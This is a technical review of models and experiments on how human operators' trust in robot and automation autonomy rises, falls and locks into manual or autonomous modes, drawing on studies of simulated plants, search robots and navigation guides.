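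Better software might raise p_A from 0.8 to 0.95, but the operator would stay in manual mode because p_A doesn't appear in the equation for that mode. Her trust has to change while she is steering. Showing the software's route on the screen could raise p_M above 0.6, or a colleague could demonstrate the robot and raise her trust by more than 0.2 at once. She could also switch by choice, if the program lets her.

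Removing the band does not prevent lock-in either. With h = 0, both modes still sustain themselves, the autonomous mode because 0.8 is above 0.5 and the manual mode because 0.4 is below 0.5. A band widens the range of levels at which lock-in is possible, but the reinforcing feedback is enough to cause it without one.

### What an oscillation needs

Some designs have no threshold. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023) proposes that the robot should match its level of autonomy to the estimated trust during stable teamwork. Hussein and colleagues describe a system by Saeidi and others that blends the operator's commands with the software's and gives the software more weight as trust rises.

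Suppose the search robot's share of the driving always equals T, and trust's drift mixes the two drifts in the same proportion. With the levels and time constants that produced the 9.1-minute cycle, trust now settles at about 0.41, so the robot does about 41% of the driving. No other smooth rule for setting the share from trust would produce a cycle either.

To oscillate, trust has to rise through some value, say 0.5, and later fall through it. But if the robot's share depends only on present trust, and the building and the robot stay the same, then the rate of change also depends only on present trust. The rate at 0.5 therefore can't be positive on one occasion and negative on another, so trust moves in one direction until it reaches a resting point.

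This argument can fail only if something besides present trust affects the rate at which trust changes. In the two-mode model, the mode also affects it. At a trust of 0.5, trust falls if the robot is driving and rises if the operator is. A delay has a similar effect because the robot's share then depends on past trust. Sampling also leaves the share out of date between updates. If updates are rare and the rule is steep, trust can overshoot its resting point before the next update, then overshoot it again in the other direction.

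A second continuously varying quantity can also make oscillation possible. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models how public trust in government AI and the intensity of public controversy about it affect each other. After a disturbance, the pair may return to its resting point or move ever further from it, either steadily or in widening swings. Which happens depends on the strength of the couplings and the persistence of memory, not on the initial level of trust. The model concerns whole societies, but a robot's operator also has more than one changing state. For example, her fatigue builds up while she steers and eases while she watches.

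Smooth allocation doesn't rule out lock-in. A rule that rises steeply around 0.5 is almost a switch, and with p_A = 0.8 and p_M = 0.4 it would leave one resting point near 0.8 and another near 0.4. The gentle rule, in which the robot's share of the driving equals trust, has only one, at about 0.78. Under this rule the robot always does some of the driving, so even a distrustful operator sees it work.

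### Feedback in published models

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) presents the closest published model to the two-mode model, but it has a switch and no feedback loop. In the study, 16 people drove a simulated car through a city with construction zones and could turn the automation on and off as they liked. In the model, trust after each second is a fixed fraction of its previous value, plus a constant, plus a term for construction. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is low enough, or workload is high enough.

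In this model, trust doesn't depend on whether the automation is on, so in effect p_A equals p_M. One level can't be both below θ − h and above θ + h, so the model can't cycle by itself, and the mode changes only when the road changes. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to let the coefficients depend on whether the automation is on. That would give p_A and p_M for individual drivers, and so a first indication of which of the four outcomes to expect.

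*Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, 2026) simulates a feedback loop between a truck driver and an autonomous truck following closely behind. The driver has a level of trust in the follower, and the follower calculates a reliability score for the driver. When that score is low, the follower widens its gap, up to one and a half times the minimum. The driver's trust drops if the gap is much wider or narrower than expected. The model assumes that less trusting drivers drive less smoothly, which lowers their reliability score again. Trust and the reliability score each keep 80% of their old value at every step.

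In the negative scenario, Li and colleagues force the driving quality from near 1 to about 0.3 for half a second. The follower's score drops to about 0.3, the gap widens from 28 metres to 37 or 38, and the driver's trust falls moderately. The gap and trust return to nearly their old values once the driving is back to normal, although Li and colleagues write that the loop amplifies the disturbance.

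In the published equations, a fall of 0.7 in the follower's score can lower the trust of a driver who expects the average gap by only about 0.09, and the driving quality by about 0.04. The disturbance therefore shrinks to roughly a sixteenth of its size after one trip round the loop. The equations have a single resting point, with the driver's trust at about 0.98 and the follower's score at about 0.99, so these settings allow no lock-in.

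Li and colleagues leave lasting low trust to future work, but changing one setting in their model produces it. If the follower could widen its gap to three times the minimum, the same equations would have a second stable state, with the driver's trust at 0 and the follower's score at 0.5. The gap there is twice the minimum, so far from what the driver expects that trust does not recover. For a disturbance to reinforce itself, then, the response at each step of the loop must be strong as well as in the direction that amplifies the disturbance. The simulation is also a poor guide to timing, because trust collapses and recovers within three seconds.

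The need for strong feedback also appears in a model of how people use AI assistants. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, has people decide whether to check an AI system's answers, and seeing others skip the check makes skipping more attractive. In the simplified version, the fraction u who skip it satisfies

u = σ(k(su − c))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, s is the strength of the social pull, c is the advantage of being careful, and k is how decisively people choose the better option. Two stable resting points require ks to exceed 4 and c to lie in a limited range. With k = 10 and s = 0.6, that range is only about 0.26 to 0.34. At c = 0.3, the population can rest with 7% skipping the check or with 93% skipping it, depending on its history.

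Biswas then simulated 400 people who differed in ability and learned from experience, and the outcome no longer depended on history. Populations that started with high trust and with low trust converged to the same state, even when people were three times as decisive. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, to chance, and to changes in c as people learn. Differences between people can't free a single operator from lock-in, but chance events and changing conditions might if the lock-in is weak. An average over many operators could also look smooth while each of them was stuck in one mode.

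### What the two-mode model leaves out

In the model, trust changes gradually, but a real collision can cut it suddenly. A large enough drop pushes the loop out of a mode that would otherwise sustain itself. The model also gives each mode a fixed time constant, although trust may fall and recover at different rates within the same mode. It assumes that the program knows T exactly, but real estimates are noisy and late.

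Operators' reliance also depends on factors other than trust. Hussein and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee in which trust follows the automation's perceived performance, self-confidence follows the operator's perceived performance, and reliance depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence. In the two-mode model, this would make θ vary with self-confidence. An operator who has begun to steer badly after an hour might hand over control at a trust of 0.4. Jeevanandam and Jain's fits also suggest that trust is not the only factor. Trust crossed its fitted threshold in nine of their 16 drivers, only perceived risk did in three others, and nothing crossed a threshold in the remaining four.

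Treating autonomy as two modes is also a simplification, since people often rely on automation to varying degrees, as Lee and See note. With several levels of autonomy, a loop might cycle between two neighbouring levels and never reach full manual control.

The model holds p_A and p_M constant, but in a real building they vary from room to room. A robot that passes from a corridor to a cluttered office and back will change modes at each boundary, even if nothing in the loop makes it cycle. To test whether the loop causes the switching, an experimenter would have to hold the surroundings constant and see whether the switching continued.

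## Is trust lost faster than it is regained?

In the two-mode model, trust changes at one speed in each mode, whether the robot is driving well or badly. Many researchers instead expect trust to drop sharply after a failure and return slowly, so that one collision undoes an hour of good driving. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* quotes the usual phrase, "quick to lose, slow to gain". If people generally behave this way, operators will spend more time in manual mode than the robot's performance justifies. Experiments clearly show that trust falls after failures, but there is much less evidence on how it recovers, and some of that evidence suggests a quick recovery.

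### What slow recovery can mean

Suppose the search robot clips a door frame and its operator picks up the joypad. Four different things could keep her from handing control back for a long time:

- Size of change per event. The collision cuts her trust by 0.2, while a clean doorway adds only 0.05.
- Rate. Her trust moves quickly while the robot is doing badly and slowly while it is doing well.
- Delay before reuse. Her trust has already recovered, but she finishes the room by hand anyway.
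- Incomplete recovery. Her trust climbs back quickly but stops at 0.7, where it used to be 0.8.

An observer who sees only when an operator picks up the joypad and puts it down can't tell whether her trust is slow to return. She may put it down late only because, as Lee and See note, she has no time to engage the automation. It is also easy to confuse how much trust changes after each event with how fast it changes over time. If each failure removes as much trust as ten successes add, a robot that fails ten times an hour and succeeds two hundred times will still gain trust over the hour.

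### Faults in a simulated plant

Much of the early evidence comes from process control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, where people could leave the pumps and heater to automatic controllers or run them by hand. In the first experiment, faults affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was temporary or continued. This shows that trust has inertia, but not that it is lost faster than it is regained, because it could be slow to change in both directions.

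In the second and third experiments, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes toward automation. An operator can therefore be slow to return to a controller because she disliked automation before any fault occurred, and her switching record would look just like slow recovery of trust.

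In the fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it, and Muir and Moray also found that monitoring rose as trust fell. On its own, this pattern should make trust slow to lose and quick to regain, because trusting operators notice faults late, while distrustful ones watch closely enough to see good performance. But once the search robot's operator starts to steer, she no longer sees how well the automation performs, so she loses this help in regaining trust.

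### Failures early, midway and late in a run

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) studied this question with a mobile robot in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*. Participants drove the robot through a slalom course, passing each gate on a given side, while working on other tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or use a shared mode, in which they steered and the robot provided some protection against collisions. In certain stretches, the robot turned the wrong way by design. These unreliable stretches came early, in the middle or late, depending on the run. The drops in reliability changed participants' trust and how often and when they switched modes.

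Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the same runs in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*. They counted 125 mode switches with early drops, 181 with middle drops and 94 with late drops. People took twice as long to leave autonomy after a middle drop as after an early one, possibly because they had already seen the robot drive well. The count for late drops may be lower partly because less time remained for switching.

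A recorded voice warning announced each wrong turn and its penalty. Kaniarasu and colleagues measured the time from the latest warning to the next switch and found no overall difference between switches into autonomy and switches out of it. This need not conflict with the Birmingham group's survey, which mentions that operators return slowly to modes they have abandoned. Only 39 of the 400 switches followed a warning, and the analysis left out any switch that came after the participant had made another turn. A slow return to autonomy would usually come several turns after the warning, so the analysis would usually have left it out.

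Those runs also suggest that switching can be a poor measure of trust. People who had received more warnings before they switched reported lower trust (r = −.40), but they also spent more of the run in autonomous mode (r = .42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own, and so accept the easier way to drive. A simpler explanation is that people who leave the robot in control longer hear more warnings about its wrong turns.

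*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) tracked trust during each run. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, describe the method as asking people to report changes in their trust. Early failures reduced trust at the time, but ratings collected at the end of the run did not show the loss. People may have regained trust before the run ended, or they may have rated the robot mainly on its last few minutes. A single rating at the end can't distinguish between these explanations.

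Desai and colleagues also found that showing people how confident the robot was changed how they divided the driving, independently of trust. According to a report on the same project on Grantome, a website about research grants, feedback on the robot's status could raise trust but also increased the operator's workload. A display meant to speed the recovery of trust might therefore leave the operator too busy to hand control back to the robot, which would show up as a delay before reuse.

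### One bad experience, and one apology

Robinette and colleagues tested how a single bad experience with a robot affects trust. They recruited people online to find their way out of a simulated office building twice, with a different layout each time. Before each round, participants chose whether to follow a guide robot. The robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour, or led the participant to a corner with no exit and stopped. In one experiment, with 106 people, a fast exit earned a bonus of up to a dollar. In the other, with 129 people, there was a simulated fire, and anyone who took longer than 60 seconds did not survive in the simulation.

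Among people who had followed a failing robot in the first round, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments (from about 93% to 40% with the bonus). Participants could only agree, disagree or answer that trust had played no part in their choice, so the figure measures how many people stopped reporting trust, not how far each person's trust fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 and a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 could both turn a yes into a no.

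People were more likely to abandon a robot that had misled them when they had more to lose. When only the bonus was at stake, 70% of the people the robot had misled chose it again, compared with 83% of those it had guided well. In the simulated fire, the figures were about 50% and 97%. Some of those who returned to a robot that had failed said they were curious, or that a poor guide was better than none. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) acknowledge that their experiments partly conflict with their own risk-based theory of trust.

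These experiments can't show that trust recovers slowly, because the robot behaved the same way in both rounds and participants made their second choice before they saw it move again. Trust isn't always lost quickly either, since a person has to notice a failure before losing trust over it. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched the whole building except the place where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) similarly found that people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the probabilities would predict.

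In a later experiment, reported in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested whether a robot could regain trust through words instead of better performance. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour, and then a fire alarm sounded. The robot was followed to an exit by 71% of those it had led directly, but by only 24% of those it had led by a detour. An apology or promise straight after the detour made no significant difference. When the robot apologized or made a promise during the alarm instead, people followed it about as often as those it had led directly. Telling them "This exit is closer" during the alarm also worked, although the exit was about as far away as the nearest marked one.

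Use of the robot recovered within seconds, with no new evidence that it had improved. The effect of timing was statistically clear for the promise but not for the apology (early versus late, p = .089). The analysis left out the 29% of participants who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards, which may have made the messages look more effective than they would be with distracted people.

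In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012), twelve people drove a small robot through floor mazes while it recommended directions, which an experimenter was secretly choosing. The advice was good in the first run, poor in the next two and good again in the fourth. Trust fell during the two poor runs, and the one good run that followed restored most of the lost trust. Recovery may not have been complete, since several people gave the robot 10 out of 10 after the first run and nobody did after the last. But with only twelve people, even the fall in trust was not statistically significant.

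### Fitting different speeds to different people

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* is the most direct attempt to measure asymmetry in individual people. Its 51 participants supervised a ring of simulated robots looking for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. They could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and they solved subtractions on the side. The model updates trust once per time step:

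T[k+1] = A·T[k] + B·P[k] + G

T is trust in percent, P is the robots' recent performance, and A, B and G are numbers fitted to the data. A sets how much of the old trust carries over, so trust changes slowly when A is close to 1. B sets how strongly performance affects trust, and G is a constant term. The model is *switched linear* because it uses one linear rule, with its own set of numbers, when P is negative and another when P is zero or more. Together, the two rules can describe trust that falls faster than it rises. Four more sets of numbers keep trust between 0 and 100%.

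The experiment collected data by *event-triggered sampling*, which records a new value only after a large enough change, instead of at fixed intervals. A participant's adjustment of the ring counted only if it was large enough, and the system sent updates on the search only after a noticeable change. Participants reported their trust by registering a rise, a fall or no change, and each rise or fall moved the record by 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused until they made one. This method spares people constant questions, but it makes the size of a change in trust hard to separate from its rate. A sudden loss of 20 points could be recorded only as four reports in a row, which looks like a fast but gradual decline.

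The analysis then sorted people into three groups by their two values of A:

| Group | Share | Pull on trust per step, poor performance | Pull on trust per step, good performance | B, poor performance | B, good performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 24.2 | 8.88 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% | −2.72 | −4.78 |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 202 | 114 |

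The pull, 1 − A, is the fraction of the gap between trust and its resting level that closes in one step. By this measure, about a third of the people had trust that moved roughly four times as fast in poor periods as in good ones, and a few had the opposite pattern.

The shares don't fit a sample of 51, because no whole number of people out of 51 gives 59.2%. Groups of 29, 16 and 4 out of 49 do give the published figures, apart from rounding. Two participants seem to be missing from the grouping, and the paper doesn't explain why. The optimistic group has four people.

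The grouping used only the speed of change, so "ambivalent" does not mean that trust responds symmetrically to good and bad performance. The B values for that group imply that a shortfall in performance moves trust nearly three times as much as an equal surplus does, a difference that *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* acknowledges. In the pessimistic group, B is negative, so better performance lowers trust in the fitted model.

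Fast change in poor periods can also be a gain in trust. When P is just below zero, trust in the pessimistic group drifts toward G/(1 − A) = 0.932/0.012, or about 78%, so someone in this group whose trust stood at 50% would gain trust quickly. Poor periods were also mild, and nothing in the task resembled a robot hitting a wall. P goes negative when the robots have recently found few survivors compared with their average so far, which can happen because the area is empty or because the participant set the ring too wide.

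In a second session not used for fitting, the worst prediction error was smaller with group models than with one model for everybody. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, it was smaller even than with individual models. But the worst error among four people will tend to be smaller than the worst among all participants, because there are fewer chances for a bad one. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* attributes the weakness of the individual models to people responding differently in the two sessions. If so, a person's asymmetry may not be a stable trait that a robot could learn once and rely on.

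### Why an unbiased operator can look biased

Many trust models treat trust as a probability that a person updates with each success or failure. A simple version, the *Beta model*, keeps a count α of good experiences and a count β of bad ones, and trust is

T = α/(α + β)

The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability given such counts. Each success adds a weight *s* to α, and each failure adds a weight *f* to β. If *f* is larger than *s*, the person has a *negativity bias*, meaning they give bad experiences more weight than good ones.

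An unbiased operator with α = 9, β = 3 and both weights equal to 1 has a trust of 0.75. A success raises her trust to 10/13, or 0.77, and a failure lowers it to 9/13, or 0.69. The failure moves her trust three times as far as the success, and she needs three successes to get back to 0.75. At high trust a failure is more surprising than a success, so even an unbiased operator will seem quick to lose trust and slow to regain it. At a trust of 0.25 the pattern reverses, and a success moves her trust three times as far as a failure. If she instead has a bias of *f* = 3, a failure at 0.75 lowers her trust to 0.6, and she needs nine successes to return.

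This affects how to interpret the experiments, because most participants started with high trust, which left successes little room to raise it. About 85% of participants in the bonus version of the maze chose to follow a robot they had never seen, and most of Mason and colleagues' participants gave ratings above 7 out of 10 after the first run. In the maze experiments, a good guide changed the share of people reporting trust by −4 percentage points in one version and +3 in the other. To detect negativity bias, an experimenter would have to compare a success and a failure in people whose trust is near the middle of the scale, where an unbiased learner would respond equally to both.

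In the Beta model, each new outcome also changes trust less as experience builds up. With counts of 90 and 30, trust is again 0.75, but one failure lowers an unbiased operator's trust by only 0.006 instead of 0.06. Under this model, a collision in the first ten minutes lowers trust far more than the same collision at the end of the day.

### What asymmetry does to the loop

Negativity bias lowers the trust a given robot can sustain. If the robot succeeds a fraction *q* of the time, trust in the Beta model settles at *qs*/(*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*). For a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, trust settles at 0.9 if the operator is unbiased and at 0.75 if the operator weights failures three times as heavily as successes. Negativity bias therefore lowers p_A in the two-mode model.

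Different rates of gaining and losing trust within autonomous mode have the same effect. Suppose the robot drives well 80% of the time and badly 20% of the time, in short spells, and that trust drifts toward 0.9 in the good spells and 0.2 in the bad ones. If trust moves at the same rate in both, it hovers around 0.76. If trust moves five times as fast in the bad spells, it hovers around 0.51.

A lower p_A can stop the autonomous mode from sustaining itself. With the band from 0.4 to 0.6, an unbiased operator will keep using a robot that succeeds 70% of the time. If she counts each failure four times, her trust falls toward 0.37 and she takes over. A cycle also requires her to return to autonomous mode. If she learns nothing while steering, the loop stays in manual mode. If the screen shows her the software's plans, and she judges them by the same standard and sees them fail equally often,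 her trust moves toward 0.37 in manual mode too. Counting failures more heavily than successes therefore can't produce cycling by itself.

The operator also sees different evidence of the robot's ability in each mode. While she steers, the software only displays its route, so its errors can't cause a collision. She may notice the many times its route matches hers and miss the times it would have stalled, so her trust may recover to a level that the robot can't sustain once it is driving.

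Each kind of asymmetry affects the rhythm of a cycling loop differently. The table starts from the 9.1-minute cycle in the cluttered offices (p_A = 0.3, p_M = 0.8, τ_A = 2 minutes, τ_M = 10 minutes) and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Robot drives | Operator steers | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 min | 6.9 min | 24% |
| Size: a collision costs 0.15 at the start of each autonomous spell | 0.8 min | 6.9 min | 10% |
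| Rate: the two time constants are swapped, so trust falls slowly and recovers quickly | 11.0 min | 1.4 min | 89% |
| Delay: the operator waits 3 more minutes after her trust reaches 0.6 | 2.5 min | 9.9 min | 20% |
| Incomplete recovery: trust climbs toward 0.65 instead of 0.8 | 2.2 min | 16.1 min | 12% |

The time constants don't appear in the conditions for cycling, so swapping them can't start or stop it. They do determine whether the robot or the operator does most of the driving. The operator's trust keeps rising while she waits, so the robot then drives slightly longer before it has to give up control again.

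Incomplete recovery is the only one of the four that can end a cycle without any change in the robot or the building. If every round of poor driving lowers p_M by 0.05, the operator steers for 6.9 minutes in the first round, then 8.5, 11.0 and 16.1 in the next three. In the fifth round, her trust rises slowly toward 0.6 but never passes it, so the switching stops and she does all the driving from then on.

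## Why do operators stay in one mode after the robot has changed?

An operator who does all the driving may keep doing so even after someone replaces the robot's faulty laser scanner. In the two-mode model, this happens because both modes now sustain themselves. The model doesn't identify what keeps her driving, though. It could be an outdated belief about the robot, confidence in her own driving, or reluctance to change modes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

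### Disuse and misuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley discuss both disuse (relying on automation too little) and misuse (relying on it too much). They report that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored how rare the dangerous condition is.

Suppose the search robot sounds an alarm at blocked doorways, which its software can't handle. The alarm catches 95% of them and goes off by mistake at 5% of clear doorways. If one doorway in a hundred is blocked, 10,000 doorways produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 84% of the alarms are false. An operator who turns the alarm off is responding sensibly to what she has heard. If the robot then enters a wing where half the doorways are blocked, 95% of the alarms would be correct, but she can't find that out with the alarm off, so her sensible decision has led to lock-in.

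Operators can also misuse a robot by continuing to rely on it after the conditions that justified their reliance have changed. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and its crew did not intervene. According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor automation depends on their workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its state indicators are. An operator may have no reason to check a robot that drove well all morning and then lost track of its position without any visible sign.

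### The operator's own band

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) model reliance as a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator sees next. They extend decision field theory, which originally covered single decisions. In that theory, a person's preference between two options shifts as they deliberate, until it passes a threshold and they choose.

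The model begins with the operator's beliefs about how capable the automation is (B_A) and how capable she is at manual control (B_M). When she can observe one of these capabilities, C, her belief moves part of the way toward it at each step *n*:

B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]/b₁

When she can't observe it, her belief drifts back to the one she started with, B(0):

B(n) = B(n−1) + [B(0) − B(n−1)]/b₀

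A clear interface has a *b*₁ close to 1, so belief catches up almost at once. A large *b*₀ means that she holds on to her latest belief for a long time. Trust T and self-confidence S then follow the two beliefs:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB_A(n) + ε

S(n) = (1 − s)S(n−1) + sB_M(n) + ε

Here *s* sets how quickly T and S respond, and ε is random noise, drawn separately for each. The operator's preference for automation is P = T − S. She hands over control when P rises above a limit and takes it back when P falls below minus that limit. In between, she keeps the current mode.

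Gao and Lee write this limit as θ, but it plays the same role as *h* in the two-mode model. It is the half-width of a hysteresis band in the operator rather than in the software. The operator's self-confidence corresponds to the threshold, because P is zero when trust and self-confidence are equal. With a self-confidence of 0.5 and a limit of 0.27, she would hand over control at a trust of 0.77 and take it back at 0.23.

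### Fitting the model to 24 operators

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from an earlier experiment by See, in which 24 people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant much like the one in Lee's experiments. Each person completed 38 trials of four minutes over three days, some without faults and some with growing faults in either the automatic or the manual controls. Half the participants heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, and the other half heard unrelated noise.

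Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of these trials. They then counted how many real and simulated operators used automation for a given share of a trial, and compared the two sets of counts. The model accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in the four conditions.

People in the experiment typically used either automatic or manual control for a whole trial, with little in between. Gao and Lee report that Lee and Moray had found the same pattern in 1994. People used full automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and full manual control when it didn't. In Gao and Lee's model, the limit produces this all-or-nothing behaviour. They varied it for the condition in which people heard the meaningful sound and the manual faults came first:

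| Limit | What the simulated operators do | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swap constantly between the modes | 6% |
| 0.27 | Mostly keep one mode for a whole trial, and change as faults grow | 79% |
| 0.7 | Keep the mode they chose first | 4% |

The other settings matter less. With *s* = 1, trust equals belief apart from the noise, and the model still explains 77%. With *b*₁ = 1, belief catches up with the automation's capability in one step, and the fit is 80%, slightly better than with Gao and Lee's chosen value of 2. These data therefore strongly support a band but give little support to slow trust itself. However, Gao and Lee changed one setting at a time, so slow trust may have made up for fast belief, and vice versa.

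The fit is also weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages, because Gao and Lee chose the settings to match the same data. They say that a good fit is not enough and call for data from other tasks.

Habit could also keep operators in one mode. According to Williams, Yuh and Jain, Lee and Moray's 1994 equation predicts current use of automation from previous use, the difference between trust and self-confidence, and the operator's individual bias. Because previous use is a separate term, an operator in this model whose trust recovered suddenly would still return to automation gradually.

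### Automation that nobody can watch while it is off

Like Lee and See, Gao and Lee distinguish automation that operators can judge at any time from automation that they can judge only while using it. They simulated both kinds with the same fault. The automation outperformed manual control at first, did worse during the fault, and then recovered. Reliance was the same for both until the recovery. After that, operators who could watch the automation while it was off went back to it sooner, and those who couldn't were more likely to stay in manual mode.

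The equations show how large the gap can be. In this example, the search robot's operator has a constant self-confidence of 0.5 and a limit of 0.27, with *s* = 0.5, *b*₁ = 2, *b*₀ = 50 and no noise. The robot's capability, her belief and her trust all start at 0.9. Dust then lowers the capability to 0.1. After five steps, her trust falls below 0.23 and she takes over. The dust clears immediately afterwards.

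| What she can learn while steering | Steps until she hands control back |
|---|---|
| She can watch what the software would do | 5 |
| Nothing, and she first arrived believing the robot's capability was 0.9 | 90 |
| Nothing, and she first arrived believing it was 0.7 | She never does |

In the last two rows, the robot's present capability has no effect because it does not appear in the equation for a belief that the operator can't check. Only her first impression matters, so p_M in the two-mode model is the opinion she held before she used the robot. The noise in the full model would eventually make the third operator switch modes, but only by chance.

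Gao and Lee cite one study in which operators didn't fully trust the pump controller again after it improved, and two others in which people returned to recovered automation without delay. They suggest that the type of automation may explain the difference. None of these studies compared the two types directly, so other differences between the tasks could also explain it. *b*₀ is also poorly known, since a medium value improved the fit by 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three.

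The pasteurisation experiment could not have settled the matter, because every trial began in automatic mode and operators saw the controllers working at least every four minutes. Gao and Lee therefore treated the controllers as automation that people can always watch. Desai and colleagues found that operators were slow to return to a mode they had abandoned. This result fits the simulation better, because operators can't see the robot drive autonomously while they are steering it.

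The model probably understates lock-in to the autonomous mode. It assumes the operator sees the automation equally well however much she trusts it, although Lee found that people watched trusted automation less. An operator who rarely looks has, in effect, a poor interface. With *b*₁ = 100, a value at which Gao and Lee's simulated operators could barely sense a gradual change, the operator in the example would take over after 182 steps of bad driving instead of five.

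### Self-confidence as a lock

An operator can also misjudge her own ability, and she can test it only by steering the robot herself. In the pasteurisation data, self-confidence rose markedly when people took over during automation faults. Someone who starts with little confidence and leaves the robot in control never gets this evidence. In the simulation, a low starting belief in manual control had a large effect, while a low starting belief in the automation had little, because operators could watch the automation at all times but could judge manual control only while using it.

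Operators can also stay in manual mode while manual control is visibly failing. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) used a similar simulated plant. When disturbances made manual control difficult, very few operators switched to automatic control, and some kept running the process by hand until it failed catastrophically. When faults disabled automatic control, operators did switch to manual. Engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command, so effort doesn't explain the difference.

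In Gao and Lee's model, losing control of the plant should lower an operator's self-confidence and so push her toward automation. The model uses the same threshold for switching in either direction, so it can't explain why people switched only from automatic to manual control. But the two situations were not equally urgent, because an automatic controller that can't work forces a switch, while a struggling operator may think she is about to recover.

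Gao and Lee found the opposite bias in See's experiment, where operators leaned toward automatic control, which they represented in the model with a starting preference of 0.3. Those operators started every trial in automatic mode, so both groups may have tended to keep the mode they were in.

Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, question whether reliance can be predicted by subtracting self-confidence from trust. They cite a study in which people relied on a system that they trusted less than themselves, and another suggesting that people high in both trust and self-confidence prefer more automation. They collected data from 340 people who repeatedly played a game with an optional automated assistant, trying to avoid collisions and finish quickly. Their model treats each person as being in one of four hidden states,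 combining high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. It estimates how likely people in each state are to rely on the assistant and to move to each of the other states.

People with high self-confidence used the assistant 89% of the time when their trust was high and 10% when it was low. People with low self-confidence used it about half the time, whatever their trust. If reliance depended on trust minus self-confidence, low self-confidence should have made people more likely to use the assistant.

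The model predicted people's choices better than the difference between their trust and self-confidence ratings did. Given one random case of reliance and one of non-reliance, the model would rank them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the difference in ratings. But the model could also use people's earlier behaviour, and Williams and colleagues say they can't tell from this comparison which feature produced the improvement.

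Changes between states of trust and self-confidence matter more for lock-in. When people with the lowest level of assistance improved on both collisions and time, those with low trust and low self-confidence moved to high trust in 99.8% of cases. Those with low trust and high self-confidence did so in only 0.1% of cases. People with high trust and high self-confidence kept their trust in 96% of cases. So for confident players who were doing well, both trust and distrust lasted. Williams and colleagues conclude that self-confidence affects whether people credit an improvement to the assistant or to themselves.

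This is the closest these fitted models come to lock-in. However, the lasting "distrust" could instead be a lasting habit of playing alone, because Williams and colleagues labelled the fitted states as high or low trust partly by how often people in them used the assistant.

Williams and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Saeidi and Wang that calculates the difference between trust and self-confidence from the performance of the robot and the person, and uses it to switch between autonomous and manual modes. Like the operator, such a system will miss changes in whichever of the two is not driving unless it can also assess that one.

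### Reliance over repeated use

If early experience decides which mode an operator ends up in, people who use the same automation should diverge. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, found that most of them did. In their experiment, 41 students each completed 100 ten-second trials. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an automated aid announced whether any of four photographs showed a person. They could check the photographs, but only by leaving the joystick task. The aid was correct in 80 of the 100 trials. Its warnings were right 70% of the time and its all-clears 84%, but nobody told the students this.

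Schuler and Yang measured how often people followed the aid without checking. Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, the average rose from 29% to 54% for warnings and from 44% to 65% for all-clears. Few individuals adjusted gradually to the aid's reliability, although the averages suggest that they did. By the end, 16 people followed warnings without checking more than 90% of the time, and 15 did so less than 10% of the time. The first group had grown from four people, while the second had shrunk from 19, a drop that could be due to chance.

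The aid's advice was always in view, and people got feedback on their score after each trial. In Gao and Lee's terms, people could watch the automation at all times, yet about a third of them still refused to act on a warning alone. That may have been reasonable, since 30% of warnings were false and a wrong report earned no points, so a quick look at the photographs was useful. The experiment shows that people settle into opposite habits with the same aid, but not that either group was stuck. To test for lock-in, the aid would need to improve halfway through.

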